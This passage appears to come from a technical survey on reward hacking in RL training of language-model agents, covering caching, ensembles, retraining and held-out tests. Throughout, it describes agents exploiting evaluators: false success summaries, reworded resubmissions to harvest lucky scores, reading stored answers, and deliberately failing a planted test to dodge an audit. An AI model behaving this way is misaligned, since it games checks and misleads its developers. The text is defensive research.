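An attempt becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1). For four attempts the limit is 1.73, however extreme the reward.

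| Rewards of four attempts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 100 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

In the top row, the last attempt is an exploit with a reward of 100. Its advantage stays within the limit, but the other three attempts look almost equally bad, so the agent learns hardly anything from the differences between them. Capping the reward at 4, as in the middle row, restores those differences and makes the honest attempt that scored 3 more likely, but the exploit still has the highest advantage.

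Li and colleagues get a similar effect by measuring each reward from a reference point that one extreme value can't shift far, then compressing the difference with a smooth function. When they changed one reward in each of a set of saved 16-response groups, their method kept 52% of the contrast among the unchanged responses, compared with 3.5% for ordinary standardisation. In training, this part of their method alone raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by only 1.0 percentage point. Their tests deal with isolated bad scores, but if most attempts in a group use the same exploit, its score is no longer an outlier.

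As the bottom row of the table shows, dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem. It removes the scale of the rewards, so tiny differences count as much as large ones when the attempts don't differ in any other way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found that this can make a limit on the total ineffective. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and received 10 points for success. At each step they also predicted what they would observe next, and they earned 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy. These small rewards telescope, so they could add at most 0.1 to an episode.

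On a hard task, all the attempts in a group often failed. Most of the difference in their total rewards then came from the prediction rewards, and standardisation scaled that difference up to the usual size. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict. By the end of training, their predictions were perfect and their success rate was close to zero at all three model sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, because standardisation cancels the multiplier.

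Random rewards of the same variability lowered success from 49.5% with no added reward to 23.4%, but did not cause a complete collapse. The agent could not learn to control the random rewards, but it could learn to increase the prediction reward by making its surroundings predictable. A progress evaluator with an exploitable error could cause the same problem. Developers are most likely to add a small progress bonus on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, and there the bonus may determine most of the updates.

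Wang then removed only the division by the standard deviation. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate at the end of training rose from 1.0% to 51.6%. With the same change but no prediction reward, it was 52.6%, so the small bounded reward had become harmless but still didn't help.

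## What caching the score does

Bounding a score limits what an agent can gain from one grading, but the agent could still exploit the judge by having the same work graded repeatedly. Caching the score limits these repeated gradings. Many developers add a cache just to save money, since each call to a language-model judge takes time and computation.

### From submission to stored score

For the repair agent, a cache works in four steps:

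1. The system builds a key from the submission. The key might combine the bug report, the work log, the patch, the grading instructions and the evaluator's version number. Software usually converts this text into a short code called a hash, which changes if any character changes.
2. The system looks up the key in a table of earlier results.
3. If it finds the key, it returns the stored score without running the evaluator. Otherwise the evaluator grades the submission, and the system stores the score under the new key.
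4. An expiry rule deletes old entries, for example after a week or whenever the developer changes the evaluator.

Caching the score ensures that the same log gets the same score each time. It also ensures that the intermediate scores cancel out when developers reward changes in the score.

### Grading the same work 20 times

Suppose the calendar program still crashes, and the evaluator's scores for the log vary around 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent can resubmit the log and the system keeps the highest score, the best of 20 gradings averages 0.54. The excess is

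0.1 × m(20) = 0.1 × 1.87 = 0.19,

where m(20) is again the expected largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. If the system accepts any log that scores above 0.50, a single grading passes 7% of the time, but at least one of 20 passes 75% of the time.

The figure of 0.19 assumes normal noise. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved a limit for independent noise of any shape that averages to zero. The best of M scores is on average too high by at most

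√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V,

where V is the sum of the M noise variances. For 20 gradings, V is 0.2 and the limit is 0.31.

A cache removes this gain because it keeps only the first score, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. However, the agent can change a few words in the log, which changes the cache key and gets it a new score. Twenty reworded copies restore the full 0.19 if the noise in their scores is independent. A judge may well make similar errors on nearly identical logs, which would make the gain smaller. If the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ, the average excess is 0.1 × √(1 − ρ) × m(20).

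| Number of submissions | Same log, no cache | Same log, with cache | Reworded copies, independent noise | Reworded copies, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The system can catch trivial copies by removing extra spaces and dates before it builds the cache key. It could also treat logs with similar meanings as the same log, but then it might return an old score after a real change, such as a one-character fix for the calendar bug.

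Averaging reduces the noise. If the system grades each new log five times and caches the mean, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.045, and 20 independent copies gain only 0.08. This requires five times as many gradings.

Neither caching nor averaging corrects a consistent bias. If the evaluator scores a false summary 0.80 every time, caching just returns the same 0.80. In reinforcement learning, the agent also writes a somewhat different log on almost every attempt, so the system seldom finds a stored score to return, and the agent can learn to write false summaries without ever submitting the same one twice.

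### What the key leaves out

If the key omits something relevant, the cache can return a score from a different situation. Suppose the key covers only the file that contains the calendar function. The agent fixes the function, and the system stores a score of 0.80. The agent then breaks a second file that the function depends on. The key is still the same, so the cache returns 0.80 for a program that crashes again.

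The agent's earlier actions can matter too. A customer-service agent that issues a refund twice may end on the same screen as one that issues it once, and a cache keyed on the final screen would give both the same score. Including the full history in the key prevents this mistake, but it also makes it easier for the agent to get a new grading, since one pointless command changes the history and therefore the key.

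The cache key also needs to include the evaluator's version and exact instructions. Suppose an old judge gave a false summary 0.80, and a stricter replacement gives an honest partial fix 0.60. If the cache mixes scores from the two judges, the false summary stays ahead, even if the new judge would have given it 0.30. Developers who retrain an evaluator therefore have to regrade any old work they still want to compare. A company that hosts a model may also update it without changing the model's name, in which case the key stays the same even though the stored scores are out of date.

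Deleting entries by age brings back the original problem, because an agent that can wait gets a new grading each time its entry expires. If the system keeps the highest score, 20 gradings spread over 20 weeks help the agent as much as 20 in a row.

### Lucky scores that last

A system that chooses among different attempts can pick one with a lucky score even if it grades each attempt only once. If 20 attempts are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is on average 0.19 too high. The cache then keeps that inflated score, and later attempts have to beat it.

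Suppose the winning attempt has true progress of 0.50 and a stored score of 0.69. A new attempt with true progress of 0.60 beats that score only 18% of the time, but it would win 76% of the time if the system graded both attempts afresh. But the lucky score also keeps out worse attempts. One with true progress of 0.40 beats it only 0.2% of the time, compared with 24% with fresh grading.

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have long faced this choice. These algorithms make random changes to a solution, score the results and keep the better ones. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) uses "single-evaluation" for scoring a solution once and reusing that score, and "re-evaluation" for scoring it again each time the algorithm needs the value.

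Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe how stored scores can harm MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for many different good solutions, such as different ways for a robot to walk. It archives the best-scoring solution of each type and replaces it only when another of that type scores higher. When scores are noisy, solutions with one lucky evaluation stay in the archive, and the final collection can consist mostly of solutions that are worse than their stored scores suggest. One of their remedies re-evaluates the whole archive every round. An earlier method re-evaluates a stored solution whenever a new one competes with it.

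This kind of regrading does not give the agent extra chances if the system decides when to regrade and does not keep only the highest result.

### When ignoring noise works better

Stored scores can also make a search much more reliable. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) compares the two approaches mathematically on a standard problem called LeadingOnes. A solution is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3. The algorithm holds one string, changes it at random and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one.

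With probability q, noise flips one random digit in the string before scoring. The evaluator might read 11101 as 11111 and return 5, or read it as 01101 and return 0. For a version of the algorithm that changes one digit at a time and keeps the stored score, Antipov and Doerr proved that the expected number of steps to find the best string and score it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

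For strings of 100 digits, this limit is 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 when noise affects half of all evaluations. Earlier work had shown that the algorithm stays efficient only for noise rates up to the order of (log n)/n² if it rescores the current string at each comparison. For 100 digits, that is roughly one evaluation in 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

Re-evaluation does so much harm because the algorithm makes thousands of comparisons, and each one gives a good string another chance to get an unlucky score and be replaced by a much worse string. With stored scores, an undeserved high score can block progress for a while, but the algorithm can get past it by finding a string that really is that good.

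The effect of caching scores depends on the algorithm and the problem. Antipov and Doerr cite earlier analyses of an ant-colony algorithm, which searches for short routes. When route lengths were uncertain, the algorithm essentially failed if it kept old scores but performed well if it re-evaluated them.

The algorithm keeps the current string's score but, unlike a full cache, grades a string again if it produces that string again later. With a cache keyed to the string's content, the best string could get one unlucky score and keep it permanently.

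None of this work involves a learned evaluator or an agent that adapts to one. A direct test would run the same agent against the same evaluator with and without the cache. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the evidence for caching is indirect.

### One test for many candidates

Caching a score is different from reusing a fixed test, which applies the same cases to many different pieces of work. A cache returns the same score whenever the same work is graded again. If an agent's instructions happen to suit the 16 questions in a small test, their score will be too high however often anyone grades them, and a cache won't reveal the error.

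Hu and Tang measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). A Qwen language model rewrote its own instructions for a task. In each round, it wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test. The system reused the same test in all 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Fixed rules marked the answers, so no judge could introduce noise or bias. The researchers checked the results on 600 held-out questions.

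Their software also scored each answer once per run and cached the result. Even so, the final score on a 16-question test was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their test scores by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Hu and Tang's formula gives its expected size for the best of K candidates. Write s for the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e for the standard deviation of the noise that is specific to each candidate. If all the effects and errors are normal and the test is new, the measured gain of the winner is on average too high by

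m(K) × e² / √(s² + e²).

With four candidates, m(K) is 1.03. If s and e are both 7 points, the overstatement is 5.1 points. A test with 16 times as many questions reduces e to 1.75 points and the overstatement to 0.4 points.

The formula applies to the best candidate before the system decides whether to adopt it. When most changes are harmful, the error is larger among the changes that are adopted. Suppose a single change lowers accuracy by 7 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 7 points. The change still appears to help 16% of the time, and its measured gain is then 10.7 points too high on average.

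Hu and Tang found that most changes after the first rewrite were harmful. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the model and task. After allowing for adoption, their model predicted that changes adopted in the first round would look 9.0 points too good with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1. Its predictions for individual tasks had errors of several points.

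Established prompt optimisers show the same problem. GEPA uses a language model to study an agent's failures and rewrite its prompt. It keeps each prompt's original validation score for the rest of the run. Hu and Tang used the model Qwen3.5-4B to run both GEPA and their own loop, starting from instructions that were already good.

| Method and number of test questions | TREC, reported gain | TREC, held-out gain | Banking77, reported gain | Banking77, held-out gain |
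|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their loop, 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Their loop, 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over eight runs for the loop and five for GEPA. The larger test made the reports much more accurate, but it didn't clearly improve GEPA's results. With the small test, GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts for the same number of gradings.

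Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain can arise from selection alone. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which revises a written guide for the agent. In one case GEPA compared nine prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several passages. The score differences between the chosen prompt and the original had a standard deviation of 18.1 points per question. The usual approximation for the best of k then gives

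(18.1/√100) × √(2 log 9) = 3.8 points,

even if no prompt is really better. This approximation is too high for a small number of candidates. The exact value for nine independent normal errors is 2.7 points, close to the median of 2.6 in a simulation by Giummarra and colleagues. In 5% of simulations, the apparent gain was above 4.6 points.

The prompt that GEPA chose had gained 1.3 points, which chance could easily explain, and it scored 0.8 points lower than the original on new questions. On a mathematics benchmark, GEPA's gain of 6.0 points was above the 95th percentile for chance, and most of the gain carried over to new problems. But these estimates of chance gains treat the candidates as independent, and Giummarra and colleagues do not recommend using them as a pass mark.

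### Lock-in and stricter rules

When a system reuses a test, a lucky score affects every later decision. A new candidate's measured gain is its score minus the current version's score. If the current version's score is 10 points too high, a candidate without the same luck must be more than 10 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

In the runs with 16 questions, the current version's score was 13.6 points too high on average in rounds 11 to 20, after adjusting for how easy the test was for the original instructions. The measured gains from later changes were too high by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the formula predicted for a new test. This is what lock-in would produce, since a high score to beat stops most lucky candidates.

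It is less clear that lock-in prevents real improvement. In rounds 11 to 20 of a separate set of runs, 16% of candidates did better than the current version on the held-out questions, but only 1.7% did better on the test. Most of the difference came from candidates with held-out gains under 1.8 points, which are too small to distinguish from chance.

Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new test in each round. The loops then adopted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and their held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This resembles the harm from re-evaluation on LeadingOnes, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs and those with new tests also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

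A developer could instead require a larger measured gain before adopting a change. If the errors are independent, and proposed changes have an average true effect of μ with standard deviation s, the best threshold for a single decision is

−μ × e²/s²,

where e² is now the whole noise variance of a measured gain. If μ is −7 points and s and e are both 7, the system should adopt a change only if it appears to gain more than 7 points. With four times as many questions, the threshold falls to 1.75.

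For single decisions on new 16-question tests, adopting every apparent improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A version of the threshold rule, with values from a trial run, did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted fewer changes.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused test. Across all the settings with 16 questions, the threshold rule ended 2.1 points below simple adoption. Another rule, which chose the winner on half of the test and adopted it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. A standard significance test rejected so many changes that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of improvement on TREC for the two models. One possible reason is that lock-in already makes simple adoption cautious, so a stricter rule mostly discards useful changes.

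### Thousands of queries to the same test

An agent can also learn about a fixed test from its scores without seeing the questions. Mittal and Gupta tested this with an automated attacker that proposed changes to a model, saw only the resulting score and used it to choose further changes. The attacker made 8,000 queries against a test of 200 cases.

The attacker's improvement on the reused test was 3.24 larger than its improvement on new cases, in units of prediction error. The signed-progress theorem allows a gap of 2Δ, which was 1.64 here, and the attacker exceeded it in all 20 runs. This limit matches the formula for 8,000 model states fixed in advance, but the attacker chose its states after seeing earlier scores, so the formula no longer guaranteed the limit.

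A cache offers no protection from this attack because the attacker submits a different model each time. Mittal and Gupta tested four other defences.

| How the system releases scores | Excess improvement on the test |
|---|---|
| Exact score on the same test every time | 3.24 |
| Score on a fresh sample each time | 1.37 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| Ladder | 0.00 |
| One score only | 0.00 |

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine learning competitions. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.05 and a best score of 0.60, for example, a submission that scores 0.62 gets back 0.60, while one that scores 0.70 gets back 0.70. Rounding scores works similarly. Both methods stop an attacker from building a large false gain out of many tiny ones, but they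 also hide small real improvements from an honest agent.

Fresh samples make it harder to learn the quirks of one set of cases, but they make comparisons between candidates noisier. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight set-ups of a language model with a budget of 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each answered eight questions of its own, the best score was 18.9 points too high. Sharing questions helps because a hard question lowers every candidate's score and because each candidate answers more questions, but it takes eight times as many gradings.

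A larger test helped as well. Mittal and Gupta's attacker exceeded the allowance in every run with up to 800 test cases and in none with 3,200 or more.

### Caches and fixed seeds in practice

*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library whose language-model judge caches scores by task, trajectory and grading criteria. The library also picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that an agent can't adapt to one fixed prompt.

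Choosing a prompt at random and caching the score can work against each other. Suppose one of five prompts adds 0.3 to the score of any confident summary. Random choice reduces the average bias to 0.06, but caching then fixes the log's score at the result from whichever prompt was drawn first. An agent that submits 20 reworded copies has a 99% chance of drawing the flawed prompt at least once. Caching the average over all five prompts would avoid this, but would take five times as many evaluations.

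AgentTune's judge can also rank a batch of attempts against each other. The resulting scores depend on the other attempts in the batch, but the cache key includes only the task, trajectory and criteria. If the system reuses a score in another batch, a mediocre attempt that once ranked first among poor ones could keep its high score. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for evaluation reports rather than training, which limits the harm.

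Developers also have to prevent the agent from accessing the stored data, because agents that could read stored answers got inflated scores in Wahi's report.

When an evaluator scores a program by running it, a fixed random seed can have much the same effect as a cache. The seed determines which "random" test inputs the computer generates, so the same program gets the same score each time. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly in search of a higher score, and Google Cloud's guide for its users, *Reward hacking prevention*, recommends fixed seeds.

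The program itself may also behave randomly. It can then score well on a lucky run, and a cache would make that score permanent. The guide advises running each program twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. A fixed seed has the same weakness as any fixed test, because a program may happen to suit the inputs that the seed produces, so the guide also advises checking the winning programs on held-out data after the search has finished.

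## Correcting the evaluator and checking the result separately

Under a cap, a false summary can score as high as a real fix, and a cache returns the same 0.80 for that summary every time. To deal with the error itself, a developer has to correct the evaluator or check by other means whether the program works.

### Retraining on the agent's recent work

An evaluator can't learn to reject an exploit that rarely appears in its training data. Optimisation makes exploits common, so the optimised agent's outputs supply the missing examples. In the earlier best-of-n calculation, one output in 1,000 was an exploit. If people label 100 random outputs, they have about a 10% chance of seeing an exploit. If they label the top-scoring output from each of 100 batches of 1,000, they will see about 63 exploits, and the retrained evaluator can learn to score them lower.

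Labelling more of the original agent's work is a poor substitute for labelling the current agent's work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can stay wrong for the current agent even with unlimited data from the original one. When the model can't match human preferences everywhere, training penalises errors least on answers that the original agent rarely gives, and the current agent may give those answers all the time.

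New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. In the reward model's training loss, they multiply each comparison by

[π_now(a₁) / π_start(a₁)] × [π_now(a₂) / π_start(a₂)],

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, π_start is the starting policy and π_now is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to give one answer and twice as likely to give the other, the comparison counts six times. They retrain the reward model this way at intervals during training. The method did better than standard RLHF and DPO on summaries and chatbot answers. But it can't teach the model about an exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons, and a few very large weights can make the estimate noisy.

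### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of repeatedly retraining the reward model. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

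In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point when the policy restarted from its original version each time. The gains shrank after the third round. In every round, the reward model's scores still diverged from the gold model's once the policy had moved far enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

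The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, which takes more compute each round. A fixed-size mix of old and new comparisons worked less well. Restarting the policy was also safer than continuing from the previous one. Policies carried over from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better evaluator may therefore not fix an agent that has already exploited a worse one.

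Retraining the evaluator can also lead the agent to exploit a different error. Once the evaluator gives low scores to false summaries, the repair agent may start to invent test output, which the latest labels did not cover. If the people labelling the logs believe the invented output too, each new round of labels will train the evaluator to reward it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that evaluator and policy can adapt to each other in this way and settle on shared blind spots. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not detect this problem, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

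### Retraining one evaluator on another's verdicts

Agents need labels for long attempts, which are harder to judge than chatbot answers. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained web-browsing agents in eight phases. Their critic is a progress evaluator that predicts the chance of success from the current page and the actions so far. They retrained it in every phase on the agent's new attempts and earlier successes, which worked better than using the new attempts alone. A separate reward model labelled which attempts had succeeded. They trained that model once, on 12,200 labelled samples, and then left it fixed.

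A Llama 3.1 agent with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 20.6% of test tasks after imitating demonstrations and on 42.4% after the eight phases. The main comparisons were with versions lacking other parts of the method, so they don't show how much of this gain came from retraining the critic.

The fixed reward model agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts. If it misjudges 20% of successes and 20% of failures, and the agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks, then half of the attempts the reward model accepts are failures. Retraining the critic on the reward model's labels keeps it up to date with the agent's current behaviour, but the critic also learns the reward model's consistent errors.

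### Several evaluators in place of one

An ensemble scores the same work with several evaluators. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) lists three methods that Coste and colleagues proposed for combining the scores: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement. The table applies two of these methods to invented scores for a false summary.

| Evaluators that overrate the summary | Scores | Mean | Lowest |
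|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.80, 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| All five | 0.80, 0.75, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both rules correct an error that only one evaluator makes, but not one that all five share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes two early studies, both from 2024 conferences, that found much the same in practice. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better if their members already differed before the developer trained them as reward models. Even then, the members shared some failures that a policy could exploit.

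Afrin and Shihab give the formula behind this limit. If each of J evaluators has errors with variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging four evaluators with independent errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single evaluator's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four evaluators reduces the variance only to 0.625 of its original value, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. The variance cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is a single evaluator's error variance, because averaging does not reduce the error that the evaluators share.

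In Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four real evaluators was worth about 1.5 independent ones. If all the errors were equally large, this would imply a correlation of 0.56 between them, at which an unlimited number of similar evaluators would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The panel could be worth somewhat more than these tests suggest, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

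Disagreement between evaluators doesn't reveal a shared error either. Five scores near 0.80 are equally consistent with a good repair that all five evaluators score correctly and a worthless one that all five overrate by about 0.80. Adding any amount to true progress and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

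Ensembles still help a little with selection. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 school mathematics questions. At least one answer was correct for 36.7% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10.0% of the questions. Five other rules, including ranking by the lowest score and penalising disagreement, were not reliably better. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average, and more clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score was overstated.

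Even a varied panel of evaluators can fail under longer optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model in training. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best attainable result at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that developers often train the members from one base model, so the members share mistakes.

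An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for grading. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters each, the averaged models did no better than the latest model alone. With 160 million, they came close to the result from training on all the comparisons. Choosing a suitable evaluator for each task may be a better use of several models. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on RewardBench-V2, which tests how well reward models recognise better answers. The best single model scored 87.19%, an ensemble 87.44%, and a system that picked a model for each question 90.44%.

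### Tests and measured outcomes

If the agent falsely reports in its summary that the calendar program works, a test that runs the program on 29 February still fails, however confident the summary is. The test does not use the log, so wording that raises the evaluator's score does not affect the result. Measuring an outcome works in the same way. For a customer-service agent, the outcome could be whether the database contains the refund.

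*RLAR* also uses programs of this kind. Its language model writes code to compare mathematical answers with a reference or run tests on software. For other tasks, *RLAR* uses learned reward models. Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table gives the two models' accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

| Reward during training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
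|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.5% | 32.0% |
| One learned reward model (Skywork, Llama version) | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Hand-built rewards, with exact marking for mathematics | 42.4% | 95.3% |

Training with the learned reward model severely reduced both models' accuracy on this benchmark, although Qwen improved on three other mathematics tests with the same reward. Exact marking worked very well for Qwen but left Llama worse than before training, so an accurate check on one kind of task doesn't guarantee that training on a mixture of tasks will succeed. When *RLAR* selected the rewards, Llama reached 73.6%.

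Checks can have gaps too. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe checks for agents that operate graphical interfaces, based on page addresses, form contents and other observable changes. They consider such evidence easier to audit than free-form preference labels, but do not assume it is complete or impossible to game. A repair agent could add a line that returns the right answer for 29 February 2028 and leave the bug in place for every other leap year. To catch this, the developer needs tests on dates the agent has not seen.

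### Thirteen rejections in a working system

Wahi added mechanical checks to the prompt-revision system whose failures were described earlier. Before a language-model reviewer saw a proposed change, ordinary code limited the number of edits and new examples. It also searched the added text for instructions to read files or run commands, and checked that the prompt still loaded and specified the same output format. The reviewer could not overrule a rejection by this code. If the reviewer approved the change, the system applied it, reran the cases and undid the change if the pass rate fell.

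Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty iterations across ten suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell | 6 |
| New text told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six reversions are the strongest argument for measuring results, because all six changes had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. However, at least part of the pass rate on many of the suites depended on a language-model judge, so rerunning the cases would not catch a change that raised the judge's scores without improving the work.

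Some of the other entries are less impressive. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed only one. Wahi also writes that only a human audit caught the placeholder rubric, although the table lists it as caught by the automatic checks. Without a comparison run that omitted the checks, we can't tell from the count how much the checks improved the final prompts.

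The impossible case began as a mistake in writing the test. One of 47 contract cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the contract honestly. Agents that had found the stored answers passed this case and scored 100%, while the same agent scored 68.1% without access to files. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. But an agent could avoid detection by failing the planted case on purpose.

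The mechanical checks use almost no compute. In one optimisation run on a suite of 100 cases, the models that diagnosed failures, drafted changes and reviewed them used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the cases used about 45 million. Rejecting a bad change before the rerun therefore saves most of the tokens, but only the rerun measures the change's effect.

### Held-out cases and selection

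That suite's pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi fixed the split at the start and kept the held-out cases out of every prompt in the optimisation loop. For the held-out cases, the system recorded only the overall pass rate, which served as a warning of overfitting and not as a target.

Wahi thinks the similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, but rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, half the held-out gain. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points.

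A held-out set stops being independent once its scores influence which version the developer keeps. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true pass rate of 70%. On 19 cases, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 10.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will look about 20 points better than it is, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Held-out cases can end up choosing the prompt even if nobody treats the held-out score as a target. This happens when a developer discards every version that triggers an overfitting warning and tries again. Afrin and Shihab state that when a search reacts to earlier scores, the next candidate's error must still average zero given everything the search has seen. A search that has learned which wording passes a check violates this condition. Wahi's reviewer has this weakness because the optimiser could see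 the reviewer's objections and revise a rejected change up to three times. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be more acceptable to the reviewer.

The usual precaution is to use separate cases for training, for choosing between versions, and for one final measurement. But if the developer sees a disappointing final result and tries another version, the final set becomes part of the selection too. As the repeated-query attack showed, enough of these decisions can lead to overfitting to a test even if nobody has read its cases.

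### When to stop

A developer who can't correct the evaluator can stop optimising before its errors do much harm. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues works as follows. After each update, compare the gain in the proxy score with the distance the policy has moved, measured by how often it takes each action in each situation. Stop before the first update for which

(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < G × sin θ,

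where G is the fastest rate at which the score could rise and θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and true directions.

If θ is 30°, the developer stops when the score rises at less than half its fastest rate. In the earlier example, the policy slid along a wall at 75° to the proxy direction, where the rate was 0.26 of the maximum, so the developer would stop. A developer who believed that θ was at most 10° would use a threshold of 0.17 and continue. If θ were really 30°, true performance could then fall, and in the worst case the rule would be no safer than having no rule.

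Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ, the limit on the evaluator's error, from the training data and method, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The developer also has to estimate how often the policy takes each action, and doing this from sample runs can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. In their experiments, following the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, with smaller losses when θ was small. They also suggest learning more about the true reward when the rule stops training, then continuing, which would combine early stopping with retraining.

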